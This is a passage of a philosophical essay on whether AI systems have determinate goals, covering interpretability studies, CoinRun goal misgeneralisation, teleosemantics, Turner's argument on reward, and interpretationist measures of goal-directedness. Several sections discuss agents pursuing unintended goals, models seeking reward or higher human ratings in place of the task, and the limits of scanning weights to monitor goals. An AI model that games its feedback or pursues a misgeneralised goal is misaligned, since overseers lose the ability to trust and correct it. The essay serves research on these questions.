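The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would hardly be enough to separate the correct answer from every wrong one. With *k* = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps come to almost exactly one full turn. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4.

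The evidence for this account is strong. When the researchers removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better. This mechanism began to form while the network was still answering from memory. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Anyone who looked only at the network's answers midway through training would have seen memorisation and missed the mechanism forming inside it.

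Anyone can check all 12,769 pairs, so no deviant function can differ from the intended one only on sums too large to test. This solves the finitude problem, provided the rule is only about these 113 numbers.

The error problem remains. Suppose a full check finds a single odd answer, "5" for 100 + 50. The answers alone can't show whether this is a mistake or the correct value of a deviant function, but the mechanism seems to help. If the circle calculation gives 37 and a leftover scrap of memorisation overrides it, we would naturally call the answer a mistake. But this treats the circle as the network's rule and the scrap as interference, although training produced both and both work exactly as their weights determine. The circle accounts for the other 12,768 answers, which is a sensible reason to prefer one *description* of the whole mechanism, but anyone who thinks this settles what the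 network was supposed to do has to explain why.

The mechanism also doesn't determine what the calculation is about. The network receives its inputs as arbitrary tokens, and we say that it adds because the researchers let token 3 stand for the number 3. Suppose token *n* stands for 4ⁿ modulo 227 instead. Token 3 then stands for 64, token 4 for 29 and token 7 for 40. Given tokens 3 and 4, the network produces token 7, and 64 × 29 is 40 modulo 227. The same holds for every pair, because multiplying powers of 4 means adding their exponents, and the powers of 4 modulo 227 repeat every 113 steps. On this reading, the network multiplies. The weights are the same on both readings, and we couldn't find out which reading is right by experimenting on the network's insides.

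### More than one algorithm

Networks that give the same answers can compute them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition and found that some used the method just described, which they call the clock, while others used one they call the pizza. A pizza network averages two points on the circle instead of adding two angles. The average lies on a line through the centre, halfway between the two directions, and the position of that line identifies the sum. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used both.

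This supports the mechanistic proposal in one way, because it shows that the inside of a network contains facts that are missing from its answers. Which of the two algorithms a network uses makes no difference to the proposal, since the clock and the pizza both perform addition modulo 113.

It would matter if researchers couldn't tell which algorithm a network was using. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained to combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects) and concluded that the networks used a kind of matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained on the same problem instead sorted the permutations into families, though this disagreement might just mean that at least one group was wrong.

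It would be more worrying if incompatible explanations all passed the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse. Which of these was the network doing?

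The researchers tried two standard strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logical steps. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where its steps might happen. A place passes the test if inserting its value from one run into another changes the output just as the same swap would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 perfect placements between them.

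When the researchers widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, and a working circuit may still work after one adds a neuron that has little effect. A part that *can* compute XOR on its own is also not necessarily the part the whole network relies on. They suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give causal grounds for leaving anything out. They also found, somewhat encouragingly, that networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to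 four tasks. They acknowledge that their toy networks are very unlike language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should have to show why.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a network is well defined. But even if faithfulness is well defined, several explanations could be equally faithful.

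All of the thousands of explanations describe a network that computes XOR, so they don't cast doubt on *which function* it computes. But XOR has only four possible inputs, and anyone can list the network's answers without opening it. The proposal was supposed to help when behaviour doesn't determine the function. When Maya's adding machine is given numbers too long for it, we say that it still adds because its procedure would continue, column by column. If two procedures fit the machine's insides equally well, and only one continues as addition, we can't determine by looking inside whether the machine adds.

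The proposal also assumes that there is one procedure to find. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) concluded that several language models do simple arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and each pushes the model towards answers that fit its pattern. Together they usually produce the correct answer. Qwen3-32B often got sums right without following the steps it wrote down, and heuristics like these are a plausible explanation. But they do not amount to a column-by-column procedure that would extend to longer numbers. The only exact way to specify the function they compute is to list the outputs they give, mistakes included, so examining the mechanism of such a model brings us back to its dispositions.

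### Looking for a goal inside an agent

Some agents have internal parts that bear on their goals. A traditional chess program has one part that searches through possible moves and another that scores the resulting positions. If we replace the scoring part with one that gives high scores for losing pieces, the same search will choose moves that lose pieces. This is a good reason to locate the program's goal in the scoring part. We also have grounds to reject one of the unwanted descriptions from the previous section, in which the agent has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it, because the program contains something that works like a reward.

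The reversed description, on which the program wants to avoid high scores but always chooses badly, is harder to rule out, because the mechanism is the same either way. To reject it, we have to say that a score counts as a measure of what a system wants because the system picks options with high scores. I think that is right, but it is a claim about what makes something a desire, and we won't find it in the program.

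Most trained networks have no separate scoring component, so researchers have to look for signs of a goal in the activations or weights. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a model's activations. They used examples from models trained with sparse feedback and models trained with dense feedback, on the theory that sparse feedback is associated with having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal could take very different forms in different systems, or even within one system, so a classifier trained on some networks may miss it in others.

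Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't directly encode goals.

The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The tasks were to sort points into classes, which is a very minimal sort of goal. The weights must also contain the information that the classifiers failed to find, because the weights determine how a network sorts points. Anyone could tell which task a network had learned by running it on a few examples from each task. The result does show that a goal may have no standard form that a simple classifier can detect in the weights, which matters for attempts to monitor AI systems by scanning them for bad goals.

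Rajcic and Søgaard also mention research on mice that suggests another way such a search could fail. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found cells that track an animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, as long as it tracks how far it has got. Similarly, a CoinRun agent might represent walls, gaps and monsters and tend to get past them, without having any state that represents the end of the level.

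But suppose researchers do find a group of neurons in a CoinRun agent that are active when a coin is on the screen and whose activity changes with the coin's position. When they alter this activity to match a coin somewhere else, the agent goes there instead. This would be excellent evidence that these neurons guide the agent, and it would rule out "go right" as a complete account of what the agent is doing.

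It would still not show that the neurons represent *coins*. They might represent round yellow things, or places where rounds have ended. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They think cheese can still be the mouse's goal, partly because of facts outside the mouse. If they are right, even a perfect map of its brain would leave out part of what determines its goal. If they are wrong, and the goal is just something yellow, we still need a reason for giving its brain state that narrower content.

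More experiments would help up to a point. The researchers could show the agent yellow gems and grey coins and see which of them activate the neurons. If both do, the neurons might represent anything that is either a coin or yellow, or they might represent coins, with the agent mistaking the gems for coins. Both descriptions fit every connection in the network and each neuron's response to every image. They differ on whether the agent has made a mistake when it runs to a gem, and to settle that we need to know what the neurons are *supposed* to respond to.

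## Can training history or design fix a goal?

A heart is supposed to pump blood even when it is failing, because animals have hearts today as a result of pumping blood having helped their ancestors survive. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this didn't help those ancestors survive, so it isn't what hearts are for. Perhaps a network's neurons are supposed to respond to coins and not to gems for a similar reason. If so, we would have to find out how they came to be there.

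Teleosemantics applies this idea to content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its proponents appeal to functions of the kind that biologists attribute to organs. They usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. On this view, a history of selection fixes the conditions under which a representation is true. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, regards having truth conditions as the feature that all representations share. The account is reductive because we can describe a history of selection without mentioning meaning or correctness.

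Fred Dretske looked for the relevant history in an individual's learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird comes to peck when it is in that state. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, because its correlation with them is part of why it came to control the pecking.

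### Millikan's answer to Kripke

Ruth Millikan's version relies mainly on evolution, and in 1990 she used it to answer Kripke. *Grounding Normativity in Biology* (Pelland 2019) explains and defends her answer. Her example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females in flight. Only some of a male's dispositions explain why his ancestors had offspring, and those dispositions set the standard. A male that turns the wrong way therefore breaks a rule, even though he has never represented it.

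The sceptic can describe a "quoverfly" rule, which agrees with the hoverfly rule on every flight so far but requires males to fly away from females in future. Millikan replies that we can explain how hoverflies survived just as well without that extra requirement. Her theory also handles mistakes better than dispositional theories, since even a healthy animal can be disposed to do what it isn't supposed to do.

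Millikan extends her account from hoverflies to Maya by treating human intentions as biological purposes too. Maya's intention to add may rest on an intention to count, but her intentions ultimately rest on mechanisms that guide her without any further intention. Pelland suggests that, for addition, these mechanisms include two innate systems, one that estimates how many things are in view and another that tracks up to four objects at a time.

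But the estimating system becomes less precise as numbers grow, so it can't be what makes 125 rather than 124 the right answer to 68 + 57. Something else has to supply the exactness, and Pelland accepts that nobody has settled the details. His further argument, that nobody could build a quus rule without first having a plus rule, reflects how Kripke happens to define quaddition. Someone who started with quaddition could define addition as a function that agrees with it for small numbers and differs for large ones.

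Martin Kusch objects that biological norms are norms only in a metaphorical sense, because nobody introduced them and nobody punishes violations. Pelland replies that this assumes a disputed account of where norms come from, since people could introduce them on purpose only if they already had intentions. The objection matters less for goals, because outcomes can succeed or fail relative to a goal even if no authority set it or enforces it.

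### Flies or small dark things

A frog snaps at passing flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the state that triggers the frog's tongue represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, most of the small dark things that flew past were flies, so snapping at one usually meant snapping at the other. Jerry Fodor concluded that natural selection can't settle which of the two the state represents.

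Millikan and Karen Neander disagreed about what the frog's state represents. Millikan looked at what the rest of the frog needs when it uses the state. The snap helps the frog only if it catches food, so Millikan concluded that the state represents food. Neander looked at the mechanism that produces the state. This mechanism helped the frog by responding to size, darkness and motion, and it could not detect nutritional value, so on her view the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. Both appeal to the same evolutionary history but to different parts of it. Millikan's reply to the sceptic doesn't help us choose, because neither description has an unnecessary part that we could drop.

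### What gradient training selects

Neural networks don't have ancestors in the way frogs do, but feedback shapes them too. In supervised learning, which produces image classifiers, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the correct output for each, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ.
2. The network, whose weights are θ, produces its own output *f*(*x*ᵢ; θ) for each input.
3. A loss function ℓ measures how far each output is from the correct one. The average is *L*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ).
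4. The training procedure calculates how *L* would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces *L*. It then repeats the process, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

Training selects weights because, in combination, they reduce a particular loss on particular examples. Butlin, following Nicholas Shea, thinks this is enough like natural selection to create functions, because in both cases features persist as a result of their effects. Natural selection depends on what different animals did, whereas gradient training calculates what a slightly different network would have done. This difference doesn't seem to undermine the comparison, since a weight still has its value because of what it contributes to the result.

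In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward. One of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each round by

Δθ = η Σ *G*ₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ; θ).

Here π is the probability that the policy gave to the action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, *G*ₜ is the total discounted reward that followed, and η sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable. The method reinforces an action more strongly when more reward followed it.

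The designer's goal enters this formula only through the numbers *G*ₜ. Suppose one team rewards its agent for touching a coin, and another rewards its agent for reaching the last cell before the wall, where the coin always is. Both reward programs return 10 at the same moment in every round. If the teams start with the same weights and use the same random choices, every *G*ₜ and every update will be the same, and the trained networks will be identical. So training has selected each agent for reaching the coin exactly as strongly as for reaching the last cell.

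Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always goes with it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

Training can select equally for two goals without making them equally likely to emerge. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was selected as much for reaching lines as for reaching yellow things, but it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The network's design and starting weights also affect what it learns, and a theory that bases content on selection alone leaves them out.

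### Causes and simple functions

One reply is that selection favours a property only if the property helps to cause success. Elliott Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls fit through all the holes, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because colour doesn't affect which balls get through.

By this test, training in CoinRun selected for touching the coin, because only the coin brought a reward. If that selection fixes the agent's goal, the agent fails at its own goal when it runs past a misplaced coin. The test would therefore give the agent a definite goal while still allowing it to make mistakes.

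But the frog problem applies here too. The coin caused the reward, but the agent may have navigated by the walls and gaps. If we follow Millikan and ask what made the agent's behaviour succeed in training, the answer is the coin. On Neander's approach, we ask what the network came to respond to, which may be the layout of the level.

Touching the coin was also only one link in a causal chain. It made the program return 10, which made the training procedure reinforce the agent's recent actions. All these events happened in every successful round, so the causal explanation fits the goals "touch the coin", "make the program return 10" and "get my recent actions reinforced" equally well.

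The appeal to causes works better against contrived goals, such as reaching the coin in the training levels and the left-hand wall in all other levels. The wall played no role in producing any reward, and neither did the restriction to the training levels, because the program that checked for the coin didn't use a list of levels. This gives a principled reason to extend the goal of reaching the coin to new levels, which a record of past behaviour alone can't provide.

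Another reply is that a system's goal is the simplest one that fits its training. But which goal is simplest depends on the language we use to describe goals, as it does when we infer rewards from behaviour. The reply is also ambiguous. It may mean that training tends to produce networks that compute simple functions. That is a prediction about the policy, and "go right" may well be simpler for a network to learn than "get the coin".

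The reply may instead mean that the simplest function that fits the training data sets the standard for the system, whatever the system ends up computing. On this view, the small Qwen model that failed on every sum just past its training range made a mistake each time, because the simplest function that fits its training data is presumably addition. Its developers can reasonably apply that standard, but if nothing in the network extends addition past that range, it is harder to see why the network itself means addition by "+".

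### Does reinforcement learning give a system a goal of its own?

A heart has a function but doesn't pursue a goal. Butlin argues that the same is true of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, even though it satisfies Dretske's conditions. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training links that pattern to the "panda" output because of the correlation.

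On Butlin's view, AlexNet has no goals because its training isn't sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The actions of a reinforcement learner do affect its next input, and its learning takes this into account. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in situation *s*. It corrects each estimate by a fraction of

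*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward and *a*′ is the best action in the next situation, *s*′.

In the earlier row of three cells, only entering cell 3 brings a reward, of 1. In this example, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update corrects an estimate by half the difference. On the first trip, moving right from cell 1 brings no reward, so its estimate stays at 0, but the estimate for moving right from cell 2 rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the difference for moving right from cell 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. The agent now favours moving right from cell 1, which has never brought an immediate reward, because it leads to cell 2, where moving right again does.

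Butlin calls behaviour that arises in this way instrumental. He holds that a system is an agent with goals if and only if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. A system keeps its goal when engineers freeze its weights after training, because its actions still result from that learning. But a second network trained by supervised learning to copy all of the system's actions has no goal. A language model trained only to predict the next word has no goal either, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs.

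Chat models usually get some reinforcement learning after this stage. Whether this gives them goals may depend on what we count as an output. Butlin excludes systems that only learn which option brings the most reward when their choice doesn't change the situation. A chat model looks like such a system if each answer is a single output followed by a rating. But if every word is an output, earlier words change the later inputs, and the model can learn to choose words for what they make possible. An agent trained on long tasks with tools has a better claim to having goals, whichever way we count outputs.

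*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may be said to act for reasons.

Butlin's account explains why a system has any goal better than it explains which goal it has. He identifies the goal with greater reward over a whole episode, because the learning process serves to promote this. But he says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind. An agent could therefore succeed or fail by the standard of reward without anything inside it aiming at reward.

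### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Turner argues that reward generally doesn't become a trained agent's main goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press reinforces the computations that led to the action, which were about trash and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but this gives it no motive to press the button, because training hasn't reinforced a tendency to seek reward. Similarly, a child who is praised for playing music may come to love the music rather than the praise.

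Turner argues that training need not produce reward-seekers just because it selects agents that get a lot of reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about other things. Mathematical theorems guarantee that some learning methods will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume very thorough exploration. An AI system that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

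In the discussion of Turner's essay, Paul Christiano objected that an agent that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour reward-seeking over time, unless reward matches task completion perfectly. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of training on human ratings, where a model can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out which action people will rate most highly.

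Steve Byrnes replies that an agent's first few successes might leave it wanting to complete the task, get the reward, or both. Other features of training could favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. Turner adds that an intelligent agent that already cares about the task may avoid pressing the button because it foresees that this would change what it cares about.

Turner later specified that the essay concerned methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the environment. The restriction matters because some systems do search for reward. A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that agents like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, include a component that directly maximises reward. Turner had already granted that AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, would maximise it too. Whether a particular system aims at reward is therefore an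 empirical question, and we can't settle it from the system's reward function or from a general argument about selection.

Turner's argument is less useful for explaining what makes a goal determinate, because Turner describes the robot's computations as about trash before explaining how training reinforces them. Turner acknowledges that English concepts may not fit what happens during training. If nothing makes a computation about trash rather than about crumpled shapes on the floor, reinforcing it won't settle which of the two it is about. We would again have to choose between Millikan's approach and Neander's.

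### Designers' purposes and borrowed words

Unlike frogs, AI systems have designers. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find the answer in the network's calculations. But its designers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores human assessors had given. With different data, the same starting program could have learned to identify people's favourite movies.

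Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist theory, on which content depends partly on things outside the system. They think existing versions are modelled too closely on human beings, so they adapt them to AI systems. They start from the idea that the causal history of SmartCredit's term "high risk" gives the term its content.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops a similar idea for language models using Kripke's theory of names, which is separate from his sceptical argument. Suppose the only thing Martha has heard about Barack Obama is the false claim that he was not born in the United States. She can still talk about him, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Kripke thought that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions but argues that their design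 serves the same function, because engineers build them to use words as they are used in the training texts.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training uses these texts only as data about which words follow which, just as someone might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books while ignoring their content. On this view, a language model's sentences get their meaning from its designers' intentions. A thermostat that displays the temperature can state a truth without having intentions, because its makers designed it to do so. Similarly, the designers of a language model intend it to produce true sentences.

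The comparison with counting overlooks how a model's success depends on what its training texts mean. The number of "and"s would be the same even if the books were meaningless, but a model can get so much right about Obama because the people who wrote its training texts were writing about him. The designers can't have had a separate intention for every name, so they rely on this connection too. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* itself accepts that a model's sentences have meaning only because people wrote its training texts intentionally. It also cites ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence.

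Neither account shows that the model has a goal of its own. Koch's conclusion is about what words refer to, and he leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything by them. The designers' intentions give the model a purpose, but a thermostat has a purpose in the same sense without having a goal of its own.

Designers' intentions also have content, so appealing to them explains the model's content by assuming that people's intentions already have it. A fully reductive account would still need a theory like Millikan's to explain the content of those intentions. Designers can also have several purposes at once. The CoinRun researchers rewarded their agent for getting the coin, but they were studying agents that pursue the wrong goal, so it is unclear whether the agent served their purpose by getting the coin or by ignoring it.

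### The same weights with different histories

The two teams rewarded their agents for different things, one for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the last cell, but ended up with identical networks. On a level with a misplaced coin, both agents run past it to the last cell. If their goals depend on what caused their rewards, the first team's agent has failed and the second team's has succeeded, although the same things happened inside both. The same is true if their goals depend on what the teams intended. If we look only at the computations that training reinforced, as Turner's argument suggests, the agents have the same goal.

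Historical theories also imply that a system could lack content because it had no history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a language model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that the outputs of this accidental duplicate would not be true. Butlin similarly accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. An ordinary copy of a model's file is different because its weights result from the original's training.

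Identical things can differ because of their pasts, as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But we expect an agent's goal to help explain what it will do, and we don't expect a banknote's origin to explain how it folds. These two agents would do the same thing in every possible level. A defender of Dretske can reply that history explains how the agent came to be wired as it is, and that content belongs to this explanation. That is worth explaining, but someone who already has the weights and wants to know whether an agent is safe to use would learn nothing more about its behaviour from knowing which team trained it.

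### Training after deployment

A model's training may continue after its release. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to give accurate answers, and a company then fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower use) with ratings from customers who prefer quick answers. The first few updates barely change its weights, but after many updates it may give up accuracy for speed. It is hard to say at which update its goal changed.

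Butlin thinks that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. Its goal could presumably change gradually too, and for part of that time there might be no fact about whether it had the old goal or the new one. If designers' intentions determine the assistant's purpose, then either the developer's intentions count, or the company's do, or the assistant has two purposes.

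Words are usually more stable. Koch holds that a name keeps its reference as long as the model's design preserves continuity with earlier uses, although someone could train a system to depart from human usage. Koch also considers Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. On that theory, fine-tuning could gradually change what a name refers to.

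Further training can also leave the weights unchanged. Many methods update the weights according to the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward it was expected to get. Suppose the second team takes over the first team's agent and trains it for another million rounds, rewarding it for reaching the last cell. If the agent gets exactly the expected reward every time, the difference is always zero and the weights never change.

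Selection that keeps a trait unchanged can still explain why a species has it, because the trait might have disappeared without that selection. But the agent's weights would have been the same without the second team's extra rounds. Those rounds therefore explain nothing about the network, and they should not affect its content under a theory that bases content on such explanations. A theory based on designers' intentions may imply that the agent's purpose has changed, because the team that now owns it wants it to reach the last cell.

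## Can the best interpretation fix a goal?

When we try to work out what somebody wants, we usually consider what they do and say, what they know and how they came to be in their situation, and we look for the explanation that makes most sense of it all. Interpretationism turns this practice into a theory of content. On this view, having a goal consists in being a system whose best overall interpretation includes that goal, so the interpretation is more than good evidence of the goal. An interpretation here is a full set of beliefs and goals for the system.

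Everything then depends on what makes one interpretation better than another.

### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed the idea in the 1970s under the name "radical interpretation". Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know. She can tell which sentences they accept as true, and when. But she can't work out what the sentences mean without knowing what the people believe, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity: the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right and consistent, and chooses the meanings that make them so. If people accept a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it's raining.

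Maya can use charity to answer the sceptic quickly. Her answer "125" is right if she means addition and wrong if she means quaddition, so a charitable interpreter takes her to mean addition. But charity gives no reason to prefer one function over another when they differ only on sums too large for Maya to answer.

Davidson's account isn't reductive. He thought consistency and the other standards of reason have no counterpart in physics. His interpreter also begins with facts about which sentences people hold true, and those are already facts about their minds. Davidson later argued that thought requires interaction with another creature in a shared world.

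Lewis built on Davidson's account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, but he started further back, with all the physical facts about a person, and asked what that person believes and wants. In a good answer, the person mostly acts in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, and their beliefs and desires are reasonable for someone in their position. The account is meant to be reductive. We can write the first requirement as a formula for expected utility, which doesn't mention meaning or correctness, but it's harder to define "reasonable" without using a normative term.

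Daniel Dennett's version is the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to do given its supposed beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do that. On this view, if the predictions reliably succeed, the system has those beliefs and goals. Dennett didn't think they were fictions, because he took the patterns we rely on to be real. But it's unclear whether his account is reductive. Whether a prediction is useful depends on somebody's purposes, and if we explain one system's goals by another's purposes, we still have to explain those purposes. The account would be reductive if we replaced the interpreter with a formal standard of successful prediction.

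In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers describes a further version for AI systems, which starts from the computational facts about a system and the relevant facts about its environment, and solves for what the system believes and wants. For a neural network, the computational facts include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers points out that Lewis's project, unlike Davidson's, is consistent with giving internal mechanisms a key role. An interpretationist can therefore use everything researchers learn about a network's internals, but still needs a rule for choosing between interpretations that fit all the facts.

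### Natural and unnatural goals

In 1983 Lewis proposed such a rule in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He argued that some properties make things genuinely alike, while others only collect them into arbitrary groups. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones in physics, such as mass and charge. The longer another property's definition in terms of these has to be, the less natural it is. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and addition is more natural than quaddition.

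The best interpretation has to match the facts about use, and it should assign natural meanings where it can. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* calls these requirements fit and eligibility. Addition and quaddition both fit Maya's past answers, but addition is more eligible, so it's what she means. This also works for sums that nobody could ever answer, where there are no dispositions to go by.

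Lewis thought the naive response to Kripke's puzzle was correct. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas someone who quadds does something different, and nothing about Maya amounts to an intention to do that. If the sceptic asks what "the same way" means, Lewis answers that there are objective similarities in the world, and that sums share one that the results of quaddition lack.

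He applied the idea to desires too. We interpret people as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday and a long life otherwise. The same rule would exclude the goal of reaching the coin in the training levels and the left-hand wall everywhere else.

Naturalness also leaves room for systematic mistakes. Smith, who always forgets to carry, gives answers that perfectly fit addition without carrying. If ordinary addition is sufficiently more natural, the best interpretation may still be that she means addition and keeps getting it wrong. But this depends on how many answers that don't fit can be outweighed by a given gain in naturalness, and it's hard to see what would settle that.

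Kripke remarked in passing that a Martian might find quaddition simpler than addition, but his main objection to simplicity was that it can't help us choose between hypotheses if there is no fact for them to describe. As Reiland explains, Lewis avoids this objection by giving simplicity a different role. He treats naturalness as part of what makes it the case that Maya means what she does, rather than as evidence of what she means.

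Carla Merino-Rajme objects that Maya has no access to facts about naturalness, so they can't guide her answer or justify it from her point of view. Reiland accepts this, but thinks Lewis was mainly trying to explain how minds represent things, and that the demand for guidance doesn't apply to that kind of explanation. If so, the objection counts against using naturalness to explain how Maya's words guide her, but not against using it to explain what fixes a CoinRun agent's goal.

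Scholars also disagree about where naturalness enters Lewis's theory. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives four arguments against the orthodox interpretation, on which a word means roughly the most natural thing that fits its use. For an agent without words, naturalness would have to enter by making some desires more reasonable to attribute than others, as in the example about Mondays.

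*Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák, 2022) discusses a different worry, Williams's argument that naturalness fails to rule out some deviant interpretations. But the more serious limitation for AI systems is that several interpretations are often natural. The network that adds modulo 113 could equally be multiplying modulo 227, and multiplication is a natural function too. Similarly, a frog's state could represent flies or small dark moving things.

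### By whose standard?

Levine raises the related question of whose variables are used in a model of the world that researchers might extract from an agent. Perhaps any two models that predict equally well can be translated into each other, or perhaps an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that we couldn't express.

Lewis would say that naturalness isn't relative to anybody's concepts, because definitions start from physics. But a coin in a video game is a pattern of charges in a computer's memory. Definitions of "coin" and "the right-hand end of the level" in terms of charge would both be astronomically long. Nobody can compare their lengths, so in practice we would start from more familiar concepts.

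Which goal has the shortest description depends on the terms we start with. The game's program might have a single label for coins, which would make "get the coin" short. The agent's controls have a command for moving right, which makes "go right" shorter still. If we started with the pixels on the screen, we would have to describe the coin's shape and colour for "get the coin", and how the scenery shifts as the figure moves for "go right". All three starting points count against the goal that switches to the left-hand wall outside training, but none gives a neutral reason to prefer "get the coin" to "go right".

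We could instead use the network's own categories, and count two things as alike if the network treats them alike. But these categories vary between networks, since some trained agents rely more on shape and others more on colour.

A machine's categories may also be less tidy than ours. The small Qwen model apparently treated sums just beyond its training range differently from those within it. Given the model's categories, the natural function may be one that changes at the edge of that range, whereas by Lewis's standard the model may mean addition and get every longer sum wrong. Someone who wants to predict the model should use its categories. But if those categories also determine what counts as correct, the error problem returns, because a consistent failure at one task counts as success at another.

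### Measuring how well a goal fits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), replaces the human interpreter with a calculation of how well a goal predicts a policy.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

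1. Choose a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. Here getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of this randomness.) These policies represent cheese-seekers with every level of success.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.
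4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

If Π is the set of policies from the second step, the goal-directedness of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π′(*D* | *I*) − log(1/*n*))],

where the maximum is over the policies π′ in Π. The sum runs over the agent's decisions *D*, *I* is the information available for each decision, *n* is the number of options, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

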